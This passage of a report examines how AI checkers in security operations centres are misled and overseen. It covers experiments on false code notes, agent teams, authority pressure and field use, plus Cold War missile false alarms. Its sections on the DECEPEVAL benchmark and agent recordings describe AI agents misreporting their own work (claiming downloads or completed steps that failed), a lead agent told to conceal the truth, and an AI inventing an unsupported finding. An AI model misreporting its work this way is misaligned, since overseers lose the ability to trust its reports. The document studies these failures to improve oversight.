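The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers fixed ones. The result is zero if models follow both kinds of false note equally and positive if they follow false assurances more.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Four of the seven models caught significantly fewer vulnerable functions when given false assurances, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

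An AI checker that reads "unregistered device" might check the device records, but accept "user confirmed travel" without checking. That would be the wrong priority for a SOC, where a false closure usually does more harm than a false escalation.

Another possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute. A model can refute a false alarm by finding one line of code, but it has to search the whole function to show that a check is absent. The researchers tested this by asking deepseek-chat only to check each claim. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During ordinary audits, it had disputed a note in 28% of its answers when the notes contained false assurances and 80% when they contained false alarms. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because the model doesn't check the assurances during audits. Difficulty may explain some of it, because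 the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the 57 fixed functions but did so for 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones.

The size of the effect also varied between samples. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances on the first set of functions, but on a later set they reduced the share of vulnerable functions it caught by 11 percentage points. A SOC that tests a checker on only a few dozen alerts could easily misjudge it. All 11 configurations came from four Chinese developers, so the results may not carry over to models from other companies.

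### Attempts to make a model check

Liu and Gao tried several ways to reduce the effect of false assurances on deepseek-chat. The table shows how many more vulnerable functions the model caught with each one. The figures come from different sets of functions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Intervention | What the model received | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Assurances reworded as claims "to verify" | +18 at first, then +8 on new functions (not significant) |
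| Instruction | An order to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 (not significant) |
| Provenance | The text of every line that a note cited | No effect |
| Committing first | The notes only after it had given a verdict | +5 |
| Separate check, refuted notes removed | Only the notes that survived the check | +6 |
| Separate check, refuted notes shown | The surviving notes, plus a list of those the code contradicted | +13 in development, then +12 in the final test |
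| Committing first plus a separate check | A first verdict, then the checked notes with refuted ones shown | +6 |

The framing prompt was the best of the four methods the researchers tried first, and the chance that luck alone produced its 18-point gain seemed to be about 1 in 1,000. However, they had picked the winner using the same 83 functions on which they measured the gain, and most of the gain disappeared on new functions. Teams that adjust their AI's instructions until it correctly handles last month's missed alerts run the same risk.

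The provenance result is more surprising because the model had the false note and the line of code that contradicted it side by side, and still did not use the contradiction. Citing sources tended to help people, but attaching the original record to each claim is apparently not enough for an AI checker, so a SOC has to make comparing the claim with the record a separate task.

Committing first is the AI version of a blind first judgment. It gave little protection against false assurances, but it was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, and it raised overall accuracy by 5 points. The researchers left it out of their final test, so this result could shrink, as the framing result did.

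The separate check did best. The model first receives the function and a list of the analyser's claims. For each claim, it must quote the code that decides it and mark the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. A second request then gives the model these results and asks it to judge the function. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, then ran this method once on 300 new pairs of functions. When given false assurances, deepseek-chat caught 66% of the vulnerable functions, up from 54%, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance.

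Even with the separate check, deepseek-chat missed about a third of the vulnerable functions. When it checked claims one by one, it also wrongly refuted 45% of the true alarms, but only 2% of the true assurances. A SOC that copies this design could apply the separate check to reasons for closing an alert, but not let the checker remove reasons for escalating it.

The check was only partly separate, because the same model did it by reading the same code. It worked because that code contained everything needed to expose the false notes. In Pell's ticket, by contrast, the travel reply was a genuine message from her account, and a model could have confirmed every word against the mailbox without learning that she was in Manchester.

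Liu and Gao also describe related experiments on what a code reviewer sees besides the code. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models cues such as a claim that an earlier automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", and all eight were susceptible. Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems by refining the descriptions attached to code changes. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that isolating the code from comments the model could not verify worked better than telling the model to distrust them. However, Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test with 100 samples. Still, it seems safer to give a second model the raw evidence without the first model's verdict or summary.

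### How often different models make the same mistake

A SOC could also use a different model for the second check, in the hope that it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to test this. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there are three wrong options, random guesses among them would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

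An alert has only two verdicts, so two systems that both get it wrong always agree. For a SOC, the question is how often they are wrong about the same alerts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that removes the agreement one would expect from the models' accuracy alone. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to their answers. Without them, it is:

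similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each catch 90% of the threats in a test. If their misses were independent, they would agree on 82% of the threats, because both would catch 81% and both would miss 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When two checkers have the same miss rate, as here, this number equals φ in the joint-miss formula.

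Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If a SOC replaces both of its systems with more capable ones, each could therefore miss fewer threats, but the second could catch a smaller share of those the first misses.

Using a different model still has some value. In the programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, majority voting helped more when the versions came from different models than when they all came from one. None of these studies measured φ on security alerts.

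### Checks inside a team of agents

Many companies now divide work among several AI agents, some of which review what others have done. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI worked together but each had private files, tools and instructions. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation or compared a claim with records they already held.

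That finding relies on automated tagging of the recordings, and people checked only part of the tagging, so the researchers may have missed some exceptions. They also warn that their results show which failures occur, but not how often each model or set-up produces them. Checks did happen where the process required them. In one software release, the process compared the output of two versions of a model. The first submission was rejected, and the release was approved only after later rounds showed no difference.

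Agreement between agents can be weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that accept each other's reports can all repeat one agent's mistake. In one run, two agents had to find a sports result but could not reach the internet. One wrote that "two independent agents, two independent checks" had reached the same conclusion, that nobody on the team had access. That conclusion was correct. In another run, an agent that did have access decided that it had none after its browsing tool failed, and the team gave up.

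#### The wrong machine

In one of the team's scenarios, a SOC was responding to an intrusion. The analyst agent held a record showing that the malicious program had started on vpn-gw-2. It asked the lead agent which machine the SOC had isolated, and the answer was vpn-gw-1. The analyst objected, explained that the activity on vpn-gw-1 was only a routine certificate renewal, and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2 instead.

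The lead refused and told the analyst to note the conflict in its own report. The analyst did so, but entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated machine. That may have accurately recorded what the team had done, but anyone who read only that field would have seen no sign of a problem. The exercise still scored 0.71 out of 1.

This is a single transcript, and the researchers had privately instructed the lead to cover up the truth, so it is not evidence of how often an honest lead would ignore a correct objection. It does show that a checker can have the right evidence and draw the right conclusion but change nothing if the agent it is checking has the final say. Under the review procedure, the unresolved disagreement would have gone to someone above both of them.

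#### Authority and the cost of disagreeing

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured the effect of authority across many runs. They built simulated workplaces and ran each with ten language models. In one workplace, a payment system had failed for 47 minutes because of the company's own change. A colleague blamed an outside supplier, and the reviewing agent had to decide the official cause. It could search the logs, which showed that the internal errors had started about two minutes before the supplier's.

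The agents wrongly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of 120 runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer records when the colleague was the vice-president. The effect varied widely between models. With the vice-president, Grok 4.20 Reasoning blamed the supplier in 8 of 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K2.6 never did.

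The simulation gave the reviewer reasons not to check or disagree. Opening a restricted record and filing a formal dissent each took 20 simulated minutes, and the target for closing the case was 30 minutes. If the colleague had power over the reviewer, a dissent also added four "career-risk points" instead of one, and publishing a correction added two.

A smaller experiment with 48 runs tried to separate the effect of a colleague's title from the effect of the colleague's power over the agents. Agents named a wrong cause in 13 of 24 runs when the colleague had power over them and in 7 of 24 when the colleague did not, whether the title was vice-president or engineer. This suggests that power matters more than title, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.07). The agents' private assessments were wrong as often as their public reports, which makes it more likely that they failed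 to investigate than that they knew the right answer and kept quiet.

The researchers then required an independent check of the evidence before the official record was made. In 20 new runs with one model, all were completed and no report blamed the supplier. With so few runs, the true rate of blaming the supplier could still be as high as 14%. Some models had also never made this mistake, even before the change.

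Giving an agent a way to check did not have the same effect. In another of the simulated workplaces, an assistant passed an employee's question to a specialist agent that could see confidential records. The specialist could ask what the employee was allowed to know, but it never did in 90 runs, and confidential information reached the employee in 70 of them. When the researchers had the employee's permissions sent with the request, no confidential information reached the employee in any of 20 runs.

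### When a checker misreports its own check

A SOC that uses an AI checker also depends on the checker's report of what it did. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 1,532 tasks and counted how often they misrepresented the facts they had been given, for instance by claiming to have downloaded a file that a tool had reported missing. Each task had a neutral version and another that added a reason or an opportunity to deceive. In one example of an opportunity, the system checked only that the attachments were complete and relied on the agent's own statement about whether a review had happened.

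| Type of task | Average deception rate, neutral version | Average deception rate, with inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with several stages | 31% | 87% |

The averages cover a wide range of results. On long tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 1.5% of neutral runs and 48% of induced ones, while Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%. A SOC that tests a checker only under neutral conditions could therefore get a misleadingly good result. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents to deceive, so these rates don't estimate how often agents deceive in ordinary use. Another AI, Claude Fable 5, judged whether each run was deceptive. Its judgments agreed with people's in 97 of 100 sampled cases, and the disagreements mostly concerned subtle concealment.

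Ma and colleagues examined two recordings from other researchers' agent systems that show what such errors can look like. An AI auditor found both examples, and they can't be used to estimate how often these errors occur. In one, an agent reported that it still had to install software before it could run a test, but included a prediction of the test's output. The planning agent treated the prediction as a real result and declared the repair verified. In the other, the agent recorded that a step had failed and then marked it as completed.

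Neither error requires intent to deceive. A rule that accepted "verified" only when the tool's own log showed a completed check would have caught both. A SOC should therefore use ordinary software to confirm that an AI checker ran the searches it describes.

### Which differences between checkers have evidence behind them

The clearest evidence is for changing the checker's instructions. One method asks a model to test specific claims in a separate step, then shows it the claims that failed. This worked in a test with hypotheses fixed in advance, but clearly for only one of two models, on code. Telling a model to be careful during its main task did not work reliably.

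Several studies support using a different model, although much of the correlation remains. The second model also has to be good at the job. When Ma and colleagues gave four models the same 100 recordings, 44 of which contained a planted failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44 failures and Kimi K2.6 found 41, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18. A SOC that chose Grok because it came from a different company would gain little if Grok missed most of the failures it was meant to catch.

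In the same test, when a strict report format required GPT-5.6 Sol to cite specific steps in the recording, 99% of its findings cited real steps, compared with 48% when it wrote freely. It found almost the same number of planted failures either way (44 and 43), so the format mainly made its work easier for someone else to check.

The argument for giving the checker separate data is strong, but there is less direct evidence for it. The analyst agent in the SOC exercise could object because it had its own record. In one of the simulated workplaces, all the reviewers ran on the same model, but only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed to spot a flaw in a contract. An agent sent the contract to a different reviewer in 62% of 240 runs, often because of claims of confidence or speed. The team found the flaw less often than the same model did when it reviewed the contract alone.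 None of these experiments changed only the data, so they cannot show how much separate data contributed.

There is hardly any evidence on using different tools to look at the same data. In the search for the sports result, an agent with a second way to reach the internet found the answer, while one that relied on its blocked browser did not, but this compares only two transcripts. Ron and colleagues found that changing the coding tool often did not change which inputs a program failed on.

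A SOC can test these differences itself. It can give the seeded test cases that its AI wrongly closed to two checkers that differ in one respect, such as the model or the logs they can read. Mixing in harmless cases would show how many false escalations each checker adds.

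## Field studies of AI in security operations centres

Field studies show better than experiments how reviewers use AI advice, because analysts in a working SOC have a queue waiting and close alerts under their own names. They are much worse than experiments at showing whether the reviewers were right, because the researchers did not plant the AI's mistakes and so do not know in advance which recommendations are wrong.

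### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues built the university's AI system during a 14-month field study. Two of the researchers, both doctoral students, worked as analysts in the SOC. They used the AI on their own tickets first, then offered it to fellow analysts for the last four months. The SOC's managers limited access to experienced analysts so that mistakes in the AI's drafts would be less likely to go unnoticed.

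Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the AI between 29 April and 31 July 2026, and three of them ran 100 of those. Use was voluntary. For each ticket, the two researchers compared the AI's draft with the analyst's filed report. Both researchers independently coded 78 of the tickets and agreed on 99% of the codes, so the results depend little on which researcher coded a ticket.

| What the analyst kept from the AI's draft | Tickets | Share |
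|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommended action | 74 | 69% |

Analysts tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to write their own report, filing 35 drafts essentially word for word and ignoring the text of 10. On 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action without substituting another. Those reports still had a median similarity of 94% to the draft, compared with 97% where analysts kept the recommendation. They were using the AI's evidence but making the decision themselves. A SOC that judged analysts' trust in the AI by how much of its text they reused would hardly notice those 34 decisions.

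### Which verdicts analysts changed

The counts that Banstola and colleagues report are enough to work out how each group of drafts ended up.

| AI's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

The AI called 38 tickets benign, and analysts closed all of them as benign. Analysts struck no recommendations from the drafts for these tickets, but those drafts recommended no action, so there was nothing to strike.

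On the other 70 tickets, analysts changed the verdict 36 times, making it less serious 34 times and more serious twice. If they were right, their review prevented many false escalations. They did not overturn any closure that the AI had recommended. All 38 benign drafts may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but the table would look the same if both the AI and the analyst had missed an intrusion.

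In the largest group of changes, 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the AI's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. Fifteen of these tickets concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a machine inside a private network reachable from outside. Such tunnels are ordinary at the university, where students run their own devices. Banstola and colleagues conclude that the AI lacked information about how common harmless tunnels are on this network, which none of its tools could supply.

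That is a good reason to believe that most of the 15 alerts were harmless, but it does not help an analyst judge any particular one, because an attacker's tunnel would set off the same alert. The researchers reproduce one of the SOC's tunnel alerts. It includes a note that a hacking group, BlueAlpha, uses these domains to control malware, and a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate. To close a case under the review procedure, an analyst would need evidence that an attack would probably not have produced, such as the device's owner explaining what the tunnel is for.

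Deleting the uncertainty also makes these closures harder to audit. Someone who later read the 26 final reports would find benign verdicts and no sign that the AI had expressed uncertainty. The AI's logs did record that uncertainty, but the researchers withheld the logs from the SOC's staff, including its managers, to protect the analysts.

In all seven outright conflicts, the AI's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues count one as a clear AI error and the other six as judgment calls. In four of those six, a firewall had already blocked incoming traffic because its content matched known malware signals. The traffic came from addresses that belonged to large cloud providers and had no bad reputation. The analysts closed these tickets as benign because the firewall had stopped the traffic. Both verdicts could be right, if the AI's described the traffic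 and the analysts' described the danger that remained. A SOC needs to decide whether a blocked attack counts as "benign" before it measures how often its AI and its analysts agree.

### What a screenshot can confirm

At first, the AI reported its lookup results as text, for example that a reputation service had flagged an address. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then changed the software so it opened the web page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft.

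The screenshots automate part of a provenance check. A language model can invent a sentence about a reputation service, but the model in this system handled only text and could not produce an image, so a screenshot showed that the record existed. It also let the analyst read the record without logging in to another tool. This fits the laboratory finding that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is easier than doing the task themselves. Analysts also liked the screenshots because they had always attached screenshots to their own reports.

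Analysts kept at least some of the AI's screenshots on 95 of the next 105 tickets. They ran almost none of the SOC's tickets through the AI in the first four weeks, but 47.9% across the last four. The researchers, who worked beside the analysts, noticed a clear change in the analysts' attitude when the AI began providing screenshots.

The before-and-after comparison of the drafts is much weaker evidence. The median similarity between draft and final report was 50.0% before the change and 96.7% after it, but only three tickets came before. Given their mean of 66.0%, two must have scored close to 50%, which is typical of a report written from scratch, and the third must have been nearly identical to the draft. If an analyst had accepted one of the two rejected drafts, the median would have been close to 100%. Analysts were also getting used to the AI and writing their own instructions for it,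 and in July the researchers added a new report layout. Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate these effects.

A genuine screenshot can also be irrelevant, as the clear AI error among the seven conflicts shows. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that displays visitors' internet addresses. A detection rule flagged this because infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data, use such sites to report a victim's address. As background, the alert linked to a page about one infostealer on VirusTotal, a service that collects reports on suspicious files. The AI looked up the hash of the infostealer file (a fingerprint that identifies it) and wrote its report as though the file were on the computer. Nothing connected the file to the computer, and the AI had written in its own draft that it had found no matching activity there.

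A screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have shown a genuine malware record, so it would have passed the provenance check's first question, whether the record exists, but failed the second, whether it concerns this machine. In this case the mistake favoured escalation, and the analyst caught it. A clean reputation page for the wrong address would also be genuine, but the mistake would probably be harder to catch because the page would support the verdict analysts usually expect.

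A screenshot of an empty search can mislead in the same way. One analyst who saw such a screenshot told the AI that its search had found nothing because it covered only one log. Someone who knew the SOC's logs less well might have taken the empty result as a sign that the computer was clean.

Screenshots don't help analysts check a claim that didn't come from a lookup. On one tunnel ticket, the AI named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its search results. The address looked like any other finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered that the AI had invented it only by asking where it had come from. Analysts rarely asked such questions, and they sent the AI a message after their opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

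### Why the rate of false closures is unknown

No independent analyst reworked the tickets. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's reasoning had influenced their analysts, who therefore could not judge its accuracy independently. They suggest that future studies hire outsiders to redo some of the cases. The tickets were also not a random sample, and analysts may have brought the AI the ones they expected it to handle well. The results therefore cannot show how often the AI alone would have closed a ticket about a real threat, or how often the AI and an analyst together did.

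Reworking all 71 benign closures would take about 30 hours if each took 25 minutes, as Ruth Pell's review did. Even if the rework found no mistakes, the false-closure rate could still be as high as about 4%, but it would show how often a closure rested on evidence that did not support it.

The researchers think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. Some of the evidence supports this. Analysts refused to rely on results they could not see for themselves, and they added screenshots to 51 tickets. On 12 tickets, they filled in details that the AI's tools had failed to find, such as who owned a device. However, the analysts were experienced and were using an unofficial tool at their own risk. The researchers wonder how trust would change if management approved it. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion",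 which is the researchers' name for the AI.

Most of the checks must also have been short. The three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes from loading a ticket to closing it, including the AI's running time. They estimated that the AI saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but the only figures for work without it are their own estimates. Ten minutes may be plenty for a routine alert, but it leaves little time to track down a device's owner.

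The AI may also have become less independent of the analysts reviewing its work. Analysts could write their own instructions for it, such as which tools to try first and when to drop a line of inquiry. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2% under these personal instructions, compared with 69.8% under the original ones. The personal instructions made the drafts more useful. But if an analyst always stops investigating when traffic looks like a software update, an AI with that analyst's instructions may stop there too, making both more likely to miss the same threats. The study did not measure whether this happened. Analysts also chose which instructions to use, so other differences between the tickets may explain part of the gap in similarity.

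### What practitioners say about their own checking

One university SOC, staffed largely by students, may not resemble a bank's or a hospital's. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 organisations in less depth. It is based on interviews with 25 people between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers (people who test an organisation's defences by attacking them).

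The researchers asked participants to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because participants expected it to lead to missed attacks. They used to worry about false alarms. The head of security at one large company said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." That company already uses a language model to help triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from distant places within an implausibly short time. The alert on Pell's account was similar.

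A few participants admitted that they do not always verify a model's output. The real number may be higher, since people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Participants blamed time pressure, exhaustion and growing familiarity with a tool that usually works. One manager said that people skip a review because nothing has gone wrong so far, then skip another, until the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Participants also thought that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI.

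Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, but others considered models most useful to junior staff. If both are right, junior analysts benefit most from the AI but cannot reliably check it. The university SOC avoided this problem by giving the AI only to experienced analysts, but a company cannot do this if it is buying AI because it lacks experienced analysts.

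Most participants said that people in their SOC check a model's output before it takes effect. Technical safeguards were much rarer. Nearly everyone mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents for the model to base its answer on, but only one participant reported using it. No participant had fine-tuned a model by training it further on security data. Participants also imagined having a second model check the first, but none had done it.

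A majority wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. This makes sense when a missed attack is far worse than a wasted investigation, but analysts who rightly downgrade the AI's verdicts week after week may start to dismiss correct warnings too. The university's AI did lean towards suspicion, and analysts lowered the severity of its verdict on 34 of the 70 tickets that it had not called benign.

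These interviews can show what practitioners fear and what they say they do, but not how often either leads to a missed attack. The participants, most of them in Western Europe, were volunteers who already used language models, and the researchers chose the five risks in advance.

Records of what analysts type into a chatbot depend less on memory. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC made over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. The main finding, as Banstola and colleagues summarise it, is that analysts used the model to interpret technical data and improve their writing but kept decisions for themselves. Thurner and colleagues report that about 31% of the queries asked for help understanding a command.

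A model's explanation can determine how an analyst resolves an alert, even if the analyst never asks for a verdict. For example, an analyst may close an alert because the model described an attacker's command as routine maintenance. A count of query types would include the request for an explanation but not the mistaken closure. The records also come from a single SOC where analysts put questions to a model, so they may not represent SOCs where an agent investigates each alert and proposes a verdict.

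AI summaries can mislead reviewers too. Kramer and colleagues studied them with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Banstola and colleagues report that the summaries the AI wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts and the AI wrote together were easier to read and could reduce effort.

### What vendors' accuracy figures leave out

Vendors have data on far more alerts than any of these researchers, and some publish impressive results. But even a high rate of agreement between an AI and analysts can leave it unclear whether the AI misses threats. The AI agreed with the analysts on all 38 university tickets that it called benign, and nobody knows whether it missed a threat among them.

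Stellar Cyber, which sells software for SOCs, announced in 2026 that its AI had reached the same verdict as human analysts on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts over 124 days. The company calls the study independent, although the data came from reports that customers submitted at the end of product trials. The AI closed 64% of the alerts as false positives, escalated 15% as real threats and labelled the rest informational.

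At 99.7% agreement, people and the AI disagreed on about 415 alerts, or more than three a day. The announcement does not give the direction of these disagreements. The table shows the two extremes, assuming the people were right.

| | AI closed all 415, people called them real threats | AI escalated all 415, people called them harmless |
|---|---|---|
| False closures | 415, about 1 in 210 closures | None |
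| Share of real threats the AI missed | About 2% | None |
| False escalations | None | 415, about 2% of escalations |

Both columns are consistent with 99.7% agreement. A SOC that let the AI close alerts by itself would have missed 415 alerts about real threats in the first case and wasted some of its analysts' time in the second.

The announcement also has a confusing heading, repeated in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*: "64% of False Positives closed; 15% of True Positives escalated". The text underneath makes clear that both percentages refer to all alerts, but the heading taken literally would mean that the AI failed to escalate 85% of real threats.

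Even the total of 415 may be wrong. ThreatCluster's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, a news aggregator's summary, gives 8,047 closures and 1,875 escalations. If these are the 64% closed and the 15% escalated, the AI made only about 12,500 decisions, perhaps because some covered several alerts. A 0.3% disagreement rate would then mean about 38 disagreements. The company's announcement does not include these counts, so they are unconfirmed.

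It also matters whether people judged the alerts before they saw the AI's answer. According to Stellar Cyber's product documentation, *Alert Auto Triage*, analysts normally see the AI's verdict and can confirm or override it. The company advises them to prioritise alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, but also to review false positives regularly. If the trials worked this way, the 99.7% may mostly measure how rarely people overrode a verdict they had already read. Alerts that the AI closed and nobody opened might also have counted as agreement.

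By default, the product automatically analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or higher. If the trials used this setting, the results may not apply to low-scoring alerts, where a careful attacker would try to hide.

Other vendors use measures that are hard to interpret or depend on the mix of alerts in the test. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Accuracy* (2025) describes the accuracy figure in its title as a "benign alert closure rate", which could mean that the AI closes 99.93% of benign alerts or that 99.93% of the alerts it closes are benign. On either reading, a system that closed every alert could score higher where attacks are very rare. It is also unclear which alerts the figure covers, because in another copy of the post Rapid7 (2025) gives the same rate for nearly 5 trillion weekly alerts instead of more than 8 trillion.

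CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* is more useful because it reports errors in both directions. On a test set of real alerts from Windows computers, 98% of the AI's false-positive verdicts were correct when it was confident enough to close the alert. It recognised 64.8% of all false positives at this level of confidence, up from 21.8% for a version that gave its verdict without reasoning first. This is a large reduction in work, as CrowdStrike says, but with the share of wrong closures held at 2%, closing three times as many alerts also produces three times as many wrong closures.

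The share of real threats that the AI wrongly closed depends on the mix of alerts in the test set. The AI would have closed about 1.3% of the threats if the set contained equal numbers of threats and false positives, and about 13% if it contained ten false positives for every threat.

A SOC that runs its own trial can avoid most of these ambiguities. It should record analysts' judgments before they see the AI's recommendations, using a sample that includes alerts the AI would close. It should count alerts that the AI would close but an analyst would escalate separately from alerts where the reverse is true. It can then have someone investigate every alert in the first group.

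## Second channels in missile warning, payments and face recognition

Nobody knows whether the university SOC closed an alert about a real intruder. In missile warning, payments and policing, people have often learned later what really happened, so their case records can show whether a second channel was as independent as it seemed.

### Confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how North America watched for Soviet missiles. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. The senators call this dual phenomenology, because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical phenomena. A heat source on the ground can look like a launch in satellite data, but radar will not show it as an object in flight,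 whereas a second satellite might repeat the first one's mistake.

Confirmation from the second sensor takes time. An intercontinental missile would land about 30 minutes after launch, and one fired from a submarine could land sooner. The satellites should detect either kind almost at once. The radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes and intercontinental ones several minutes after that. Waiting for the radars used up time that bombers needed to take off.

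Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts. In the two largest false alarms, the fault lay in NORAD's computers, so the direct lines were the channel that could show the warnings were false.

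### The North American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre called William Odom, a military aide at the White House. One of three West Coast radars had reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have brought the defence secretary and the national security adviser into the call. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

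The officer was right that there was no attack, but the reasoning was risky. Under the review procedure for alerts, missing confirmation is a reason to escalate. The lack of detections by the other radars was evidence against an attack only if they were working and could have detected a missile, and Odom does not say whether they could.

A second radar was also a weak choice of second channel. Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit, although *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) reported two days after the event that this was looking less likely. If a rocket body did cause the alarm, another radar could have tracked the same object and wrongly confirmed the launch. A satellite detecting the heat of a missile's motor would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

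The alarm of 9 November 1979 was far larger. A simulated attack from a test got into NORAD's live system and filled its display with missiles. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number at 1,400. A White House file, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), contains the explanation that defence secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars and satellites were working normally and detected no missiles or launches.

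Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds, and NORAD's own staff did in about a minute. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the participants concluded that the attack was not real. Eight minutes after the test data appeared, NORAD stated that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Nobody asked the president to decide anything. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

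The same attack appeared on the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon because all of them were showing the output of one computer. This made the attack look better confirmed than it was. A SOC has the same problem when a dashboard, a ticket and a chat message all repeat one AI verdict.

Investigators never established exactly what had gone wrong. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, wrote after four months of tests that they could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The officers on duty did not need to know the cause as long as they had a source that the fault could not affect.

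The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff reported no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

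All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and NORAD's commander confirmed that there was none. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper (Budura, 1980), also records that no sensor detected anything.

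The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent out a blank warning in the same format as a real one, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff did not see the false numbers. SAC's phone call was useful because it reached people whose information had not passed through the faulty chip. The alarm recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

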